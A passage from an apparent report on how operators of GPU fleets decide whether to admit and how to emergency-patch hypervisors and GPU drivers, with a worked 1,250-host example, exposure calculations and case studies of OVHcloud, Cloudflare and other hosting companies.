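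Updating the driver in a confidential guest requires action by more than one company, because the new driver changes the guest's measurement and the key-release authority must approve the new value. If the operator starts the updated guest before that approval, the guest can't get the model's key and the service stays down. NVIDIA's list of things for the parties to agree on does not include a deadline for approving an urgent fix, and the parties would benefit from adding one.

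By default, NVIDIA gives the key-release authority no control over hosts or virtual machines. A single company can benefit from the same separation, because an employee who can both approve a driver's measurement and install the driver can admit any driver.

NVIDIA accepts that high-assurance deployments may need source review or an outside audit of code that handles customers' data, as well as a review of the code's bill of materials or evidence of a reproducible build. Taken literally, this applies to much of NVIDIA's own software, since its CUDA libraries handle every prompt and answer. Because those libraries are closed, customers would have to get the evidence from NVIDIA.

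### A fleet of 1,250 hosts

Suppose an operator has 1,250 hosts with eight GPUs each, or 10,000 GPUs. It is considering release 4.1 of a hypervisor from an outside vendor. It is also considering upgrading its GPU driver from release 11.4 to 12.0, the first release in a new branch. The driver package includes a kernel module, GPU firmware and a vGPU manager.

Its engineers collect the following evidence.

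| What the operator relies on | Hypervisor 4.1 | Driver 12.0 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The files are the vendor's | Valid signature. The vendor supplied the source in confidence, and the operator's rebuild matches the binary | Valid signatures. The operator builds the open kernel module itself | Nobody outside the vendor can rebuild the vGPU manager or firmware |
| The vendor acted in good faith | An outside firm read the source. The contract includes a warranty | The contract includes a warranty | Nobody independent has read the driver's closed parts |
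| The code has few exploitable flaws | An outside firm audited release 4.0, and the vendor repaired the serious findings | The vendor supplied a summary of its fuzzing | The audit doesn't cover the changes in 4.1. Branch 12 has no track record |
| The code does what it should | The operator's tests passed | A short training run gave the same results as on 11.4 | Neither component has a proof |
| Something else limits the damage | Nothing, for ordinary guests | In a guest, the hypervisor and IOMMU. On the host, nothing limits the vGPU manager | The vGPU manager has the host's full privileges |
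| The approved version is running | The host's measurements match a clean machine | The guest's and GPU's measurements match approved values | The values show which version is running, not whether it is sound |

#### Training the organisation's own models

In this case, every host runs one guest. The guest has all eight GPUs passed through to it and runs only the organisation's own training code. The operator wants to keep the weights secret and the training run correct. It expects attacks through a malicious software package or a stolen staff account.

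The operator admits the hypervisor and tolerates the missing audit of the changes in 4.1, because an escape would expose few extra secrets. The guest already holds all the weights on that host. An escape would still let an attacker survive a reinstallation of the guest and perhaps reach the management network.

The driver matters more, since it handles the weights and could corrupt the run without anyone noticing. The operator admits it on three conditions: engineers must not change driver branches during a run, the network must cap outgoing traffic from the training hosts, and the approval expires after six months. The head of the research programme accepts the remaining risk.

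#### Renting to strangers

Now suppose the operator rents out the same hosts, with two guests sharing each GPU through the vGPU manager. That makes 16 guests per host and 20,000 in all. If one guest in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, two attackers are on the fleet at any moment, each with full control of a virtual machine. The main security requirement is that no guest can take over a host or read another tenant's data.

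The gap in the hypervisor's audit is now serious because strangers can reach the code that changed. The operator admits version 4.1 on condition that nested virtualisation is off, guests get only the virtual devices they need, and an outside firm reviews the changes since 4.0 before the first tenant arrives.

The operator refuses the new vGPU manager because it runs unconfined on the host and nobody independent has examined it. Tenants who need branch 12 can rent whole GPUs by pass-through instead. The operator then doesn't have to approve the vGPU manager, only the 12.0 firmware for cards that will pass to other customers.

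The evidence about the vendor's files was the same in both cases, but the answers differ because the attackers start with different access and part of the driver moves from a guest to the host.

An operator that refuses 12.0 stays on 11.4 and needs to decide separately whether to keep running it. If the vendor plans to stop fixing branch 11 in nine months, the operator has that long to obtain a review, find another supplier or stop sharing GPUs.

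### When an approval ends early

An approval can stop being valid before its expiry date, even if nobody installs anything. If the operator of the training fleet starts renting out idle hosts at weekends, that changes who might attack them, and the operator needs to decide again whether to admit the component. Turning on nested virtualisation or moving two tenants onto one host also changes the assumptions behind the approval. So does a new law that lets a government give orders to the vendor.

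A fix can be provisional. An operator that approved the PwnEscape repair has reason to review its approval when the fuller check Gerke reported arrives.

Operators also need to confirm that a fix is in place. ITLDC's *CVE-2026-99999*, a hosting company's advice on PwnEscape, warns against judging this by the kernel's version number. Linux distributions often add a fix to an older kernel, so a fixed kernel can look out of date. A host can also have the fixed kernel installed while still running the old one, because a new kernel normally takes effect only after a restart.

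### A serious flaw in the driver

Three months later, the driver's vendor announces a flaw in code that branches 11 and 12 share. The flaw lets any program that can send commands to the GPU write to the memory of the kernel that the driver code runs in. That is the guest's kernel on the training fleet and the host's on the rental fleet. The vendor publishes fixed releases, 11.5 and 12.1, and somebody else publishes a working attack.

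The operator can replace the driver on 5% of its hosts at a time, which is 62 or 63 hosts. Each batch takes two hours, so the whole fleet takes

20 × 2 = 40 hours

If each host stays exposed until its batch ends, the average host is exposed for 21 hours. Across 1,250 hosts, that is 26,250 host-hours. Testing the fix for 24 hours first raises the total to 56,250.

A temporary mitigation changes the comparison. Suppose the vendor also describes a setting that blocks 80% of the ways to reach the flaw, and the operator can apply it to every host by the fourth hour. Counting the later hours at one-fifth of their length gives these totals:

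| Plan | Equivalent host-hours of full exposure |
|---|---|
| Test for 24 hours, then replace | 56,250 |
| Replace at once | 26,250 |
| Apply the setting, test for 24 hours, then replace | 15,250 |
| Apply the setting and replace at once | 9,150 |

Even an imperfect mitigation followed by a day of testing gives less exposure than replacing the driver immediately without one. However, the figures overstate the mitigation's benefit, because an attacker who knows about the setting will use the 20% it leaves open.

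Testing is worth the delay if it prevents enough damage. Suppose attackers take over one rental host per 100,000 host-hours of full exposure. Without the setting, the extra day adds an expected 0.3 takeovers. Suppose also that the new release has a 2% chance of containing a fault that appears after 12 hours of use. An operator that started at once would have updated six batches, or 375 hosts, by then, so its expected loss is 7.5 hosts. Most operators would rather lose 7.5 hosts temporarily than accept an expected 0.3 more takeovers, which could expose their tenants' data, so the rental operator should start replacing at once.

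On the training fleet, an attacker first has to get a program into a guest. If takeovers are a hundred times rarer there, the extra day adds only 0.003. A driver fault could also spoil weeks of training, so testing first makes more sense.

Replacing the driver in batches suits a training fleet poorly if one job uses all the GPUs, because each batch would interrupt the job. If every restart wasted half an hour on 10,000 GPUs, 20 restarts would waste 100,000 GPU-hours. Stopping once for three hours to update everything would waste 30,000. The operator could test 12.1 on a few spare hosts for a day and then stop the job when it next saves its progress.

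### Staged release at OVHcloud

Releasing an update in stages also tests it, since an operator can stop if the first hosts fail. The French cloud company OVHcloud patched the Januscape vulnerability this way on tens of thousands of hosts, which carried about a million virtual machines (Levrard, 2026, *CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) patch campaign*).

The alert reached OVHcloud on the afternoon of 7 July. By that evening its engineers had added the fix to their own kernels and confirmed in a lab that the attack no longer crashed a host. The executive committee approved the plan, accepting that some customers would lose service without having agreed to it. Work began in Sydney the next day, because the region was small and it was night there during European office hours. OVHcloud finished on day 11.

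Engineers put the repaired kernel on hosts before the restarts began, so a host that crashed under a customer's attack while waiting its turn would come back with the fix. They also avoided restarting two hosts at once if both ran virtual machines from the same customer's project, although they could not guarantee this everywhere.

There was no trouble in Sydney, but some virtual machines in the first European wave did not restart. A background service had been shutting them down without notifying the management software. Later, forced restarts probably interrupted disk writes, and several machines had corrupted data. The restart procedure caused these problems, so testing the repaired kernel alone would not have revealed them. An operator can reduce this risk by rehearsing a full replacement, with real workloads, before an emergency.

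On the first night, about 20 to 30 of 6,000 hosts failed to come back on their own, with faults such as bad memory sticks. At that rate, the invented fleet would lose four to six hosts, or about one host in every three to five batches. OVHcloud suspended a wave if more than 15 hosts were down at once in its largest regions, or more than five elsewhere. Five failures in a batch of 62 would strongly suggest a problem worse than ordinary hardware faults.

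A smaller company can update faster. IceHosting's *Emergency maintenance critical Linux vulnerability* reports that the Dutch hosting company began updating an hour after its Linux distributor supplied the Januscape fix, and finished that evening. It moved running virtual machines to other hosts, pausing most of them for only 100 to 200 milliseconds. Claranet's *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)* (2026) also reports updating without downtime. OVHcloud used this method only for critical machines, because moving all of them would have taken months. It may be harder still on GPU hosts, where the contents of the GPU's memory would also have to be moved.

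How soon an operator can start patching depends on its supplier. According to IceHosting, kernel developers had fixed the Januscape vulnerability on 16 June, three weeks before the company received a patched package. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) told its customers that Talos Linux, a system for running container clusters, still had no patched image when the attack became public on 6 July. OVHcloud avoided the wait by building its own kernel. An operator can't do that with a closed-source hypervisor or vGPU manager, so it has good reason to ask the supplier to commit to a repair time before admitting one.

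### Temporary filters

Two hosting companies responded differently to PwnEscape. Clubic, citing the German outlet Heise, reports that Netcup began restarting its virtualisation servers to install the fix. Hetzner instead temporarily filtered out the dangerous behaviour using eBPF, a Linux technology for running small programs inside the kernel. Restarting to install the fix removes the flaw but interrupts customers, while a filter takes effect sooner but works only if the people who wrote it understood every way to reach the flaw. Neither choice looks wrong on the public evidence, since nobody has reported a malicious attack that used PwnEscape.

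Some operators had no fix to install. iTnews reports that SUSE and Ubuntu were still working on fixes at the end of October, about two weeks after the disclosure.

Cloudflare, which runs servers in 330 cities, built a filter for another kernel flaw, Copy Fail, which let any user of a Linux machine become root. Cloudflare normally builds a new kernel about once a week, tries it in test data centres and restarts its servers on a four-week cycle. This usually puts repairs in place before a flaw becomes public. Arges, Zaman and Islam write in *How Cloudflare responded to the “Copy Fail” Linux vulnerability* that this did not happen with Copy Fail because kernel developers had not yet added a month-old repair to the version that Cloudflare mainly used.

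Cloudflare first tried to mitigate the flaw by removing the faulty kernel module. Within hours it had tested this in one data centre and found that its own software needed the module. Engineers then wrote a filter that let only approved programs use the module. Before turning it on, they checked which programs across the fleet used the module and found only one legitimate one. The filter was protecting every server by the evening after the disclosure, and restarts with the repaired kernel began four days later.

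Cloudflare also searched its logs for attacks in the 48 hours before the disclosure. This search is an important part of any emergency update, because installing the patch doesn't remove an attacker already on the machine.

OVHcloud rejected filters and similar measures for Januscape. Turning off nested virtualisation would have blocked the attack, but OVHcloud itself needed the feature to move running machines between hosts, and it didn't know which customers used it. It also rejected live patching, which changes a kernel while it runs, because allowing such changes would have weakened the kernel's defences. FusionArc Hosting's *URGENT* (2026) describes the opposite choice for the Fragnesia flaw, where the company patched its running kernels and disabled the affected modules to avoid restarts.

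A mitigation can also make a company too confident. Pulsed Media told customers in *Linux kernel security update your service is protected no action needed* that a temporary measure protected them and that the permanent fix would follow during normally scheduled restarts. It later reported in *18 nodes compromised 370 customers affected Copy Fail or Dirty Frag* that attackers had broken into 18 of its servers. The company named two possible flaws without settling on one, so the measure may have failed, or the attackers may have used a flaw that the measure didn't cover.

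A filter therefore needs an owner and an end date, like any other admitted component. Once Talos had a patched kernel, Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) told users to upgrade and turn nested virtualisation back on. An operator whose tenants never use the feature would have good reason to leave it off.

These accounts describe how companies handled emergencies. The fullest, from Cloudflare and OVHcloud, do not state what evidence each company requires before it admits an ordinary release from an outside vendor. Neither company is an AI laboratory, and their methods suit fleets of many small, separate workloads better than a single training job.

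### Checks to keep in an emergency

An operator in a hurry may skip the check on where an update came from. In August 2026 an attacker exploited this gap to attack Virtualizor, a control panel for virtual machines. Sakel reports in *Virtualizor compromised* that the attacker diverted internet traffic meant for Virtualizor's servers for about 33 hours, obtained a valid certificate for the connection and sent out an altered update. Virtualizor could not list the affected customers. A server that fetched updates automatically in those hours could have received the altered one, even over a connection that appeared secure.

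Comparing the file's hash with a value from a separate source takes minutes, so even the rental operator should do it before the first batch. Reading the whole change or repeating a two-week trial can wait.

Some review of the repair is still worthwhile. Tech Times' *Fragnesia Flaw Hands Linux Users Root Access* (2026) reports that a repair for an earlier flaw, Dirty Frag, accidentally created Fragnesia. Operators that installed the Dirty Frag repair on the first day were right to do so, because attack code was circulating, but they had to update again within about a week.

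### Withdrawing the old version's approval

The operator also has to remove 11.4 and 12.0 from its list of approved versions. Removing them immediately could shut out hosts still waiting for the update, but waiting until hour 40 would leave time for a rollback attack.

The operator can withdraw approval of a flawed version in two stages. When the flaw becomes public, the operator stops placing new tenants on hosts running the old version and refuses new keys to any host that starts it. Hosts already running it may continue until their batch is updated. After the last batch, the operator withdraws approval entirely and treats any further report of the old version as a sign of a possible attack.

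If 12.1 crashes hosts, the usual remedy is to return to 12.0, but an attack on 12.0 is now public. The operator might accept that risk on the training fleet for a few days, with the mitigation on and new software packages blocked. On the rental fleet, it should take the affected hosts out of service or run one tenant per host until the vendor supplies another release.

Chips that enforce a minimum firmware version may not be able to return to an older release. If the operator raises the minimum while updating the first batch of cards and the new firmware proves faulty, those cards can't go back. It is safer to raise the minimum after the new version has run on the whole fleet for a while.

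### Whether an isolated site has to install the fix

In May 2026, NVIDIA announced a use-after-free flaw in its drivers with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. An attacker needs local access, meaning the ability to run code on the machine. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a question on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether a financial company had to install the fix on GPU servers with no outside network connection. The servers ran five driver versions from three branches, and every update had to go through an offline transfer and a formal change process.

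The case for leaving the drivers alone has four premises.

1. Only someone who can already run code on a server can use the flaw.
2. Outsiders can't run code there, because the site has no outside connection.
3. The people who can run code there are trustworthy.
4. Installing an update has risks of its own.

Therefore the update does more harm than good.

The first premise is true and does reduce the danger. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes local flaws as significantly less dangerous than remote ones, but adds that attackers often combine the two. A local flaw lets an attacker with only a small foothold take control of the whole machine.

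Isolating an AI server doesn't necessarily keep malicious code off it, because staff still have to bring in model files, container images and software libraries. A malicious library would run on the server just as a local user's program does. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, reached an isolated plant this way, probably on USB drives. Isolation makes it much harder to steal data or send the malware new commands, but malware that only corrupts results or destroys files doesn't need a network connection.

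Much depends on the third premise. If two administrators are the only people who use the servers, the flaw gives them almost no access they don't already have. But financial companies commonly divide authority so that no single employee can both make a change and hide it. An analyst who can submit GPU jobs could use a driver flaw to take over the kernel, then read other teams' data or alter the logs. That would defeat the division of authority, so the flaw matters even if the company doesn't suspect any particular analyst.

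A driver update can introduce a new flaw or stop a workload from running, and transferring it brings outside files into the site. As part of the transfer process, staff can check the file's hash on a separate machine and try the driver on one server first. These risks are a reason to test the update, but they justify permanently leaving the flaw it fixes in place only if that flaw is nearly useless to everyone who can reach the servers.

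The argument therefore holds for a site with a few fully trusted users and tightly controlled imports. For a site with many users, it supports a slower schedule, perhaps waiting for the next planned maintenance within a month or so, but not indefinite delay. In the meantime, the company could restrict who may submit GPU jobs and stop importing new software.

Whether the update is "mandatory" is partly a legal question that NVIDIA can't answer, since it depends on the company's contracts and regulators. Some authorities treat local flaws as urgent. Tech Times reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to deal with Copy Fail, another local flaw, though that deadline doesn't bind a private financial company.

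The writer also asked which fixed version each server needed. The company had no enterprise support contract with NVIDIA, and Dell, which made the servers, had referred the question to NVIDIA. If one of the three branches no longer receives fixes, the company will have to move the servers on it to a new branch, which needs its own admission decision. The company could more easily have settled who answers such questions before it admitted the drivers.
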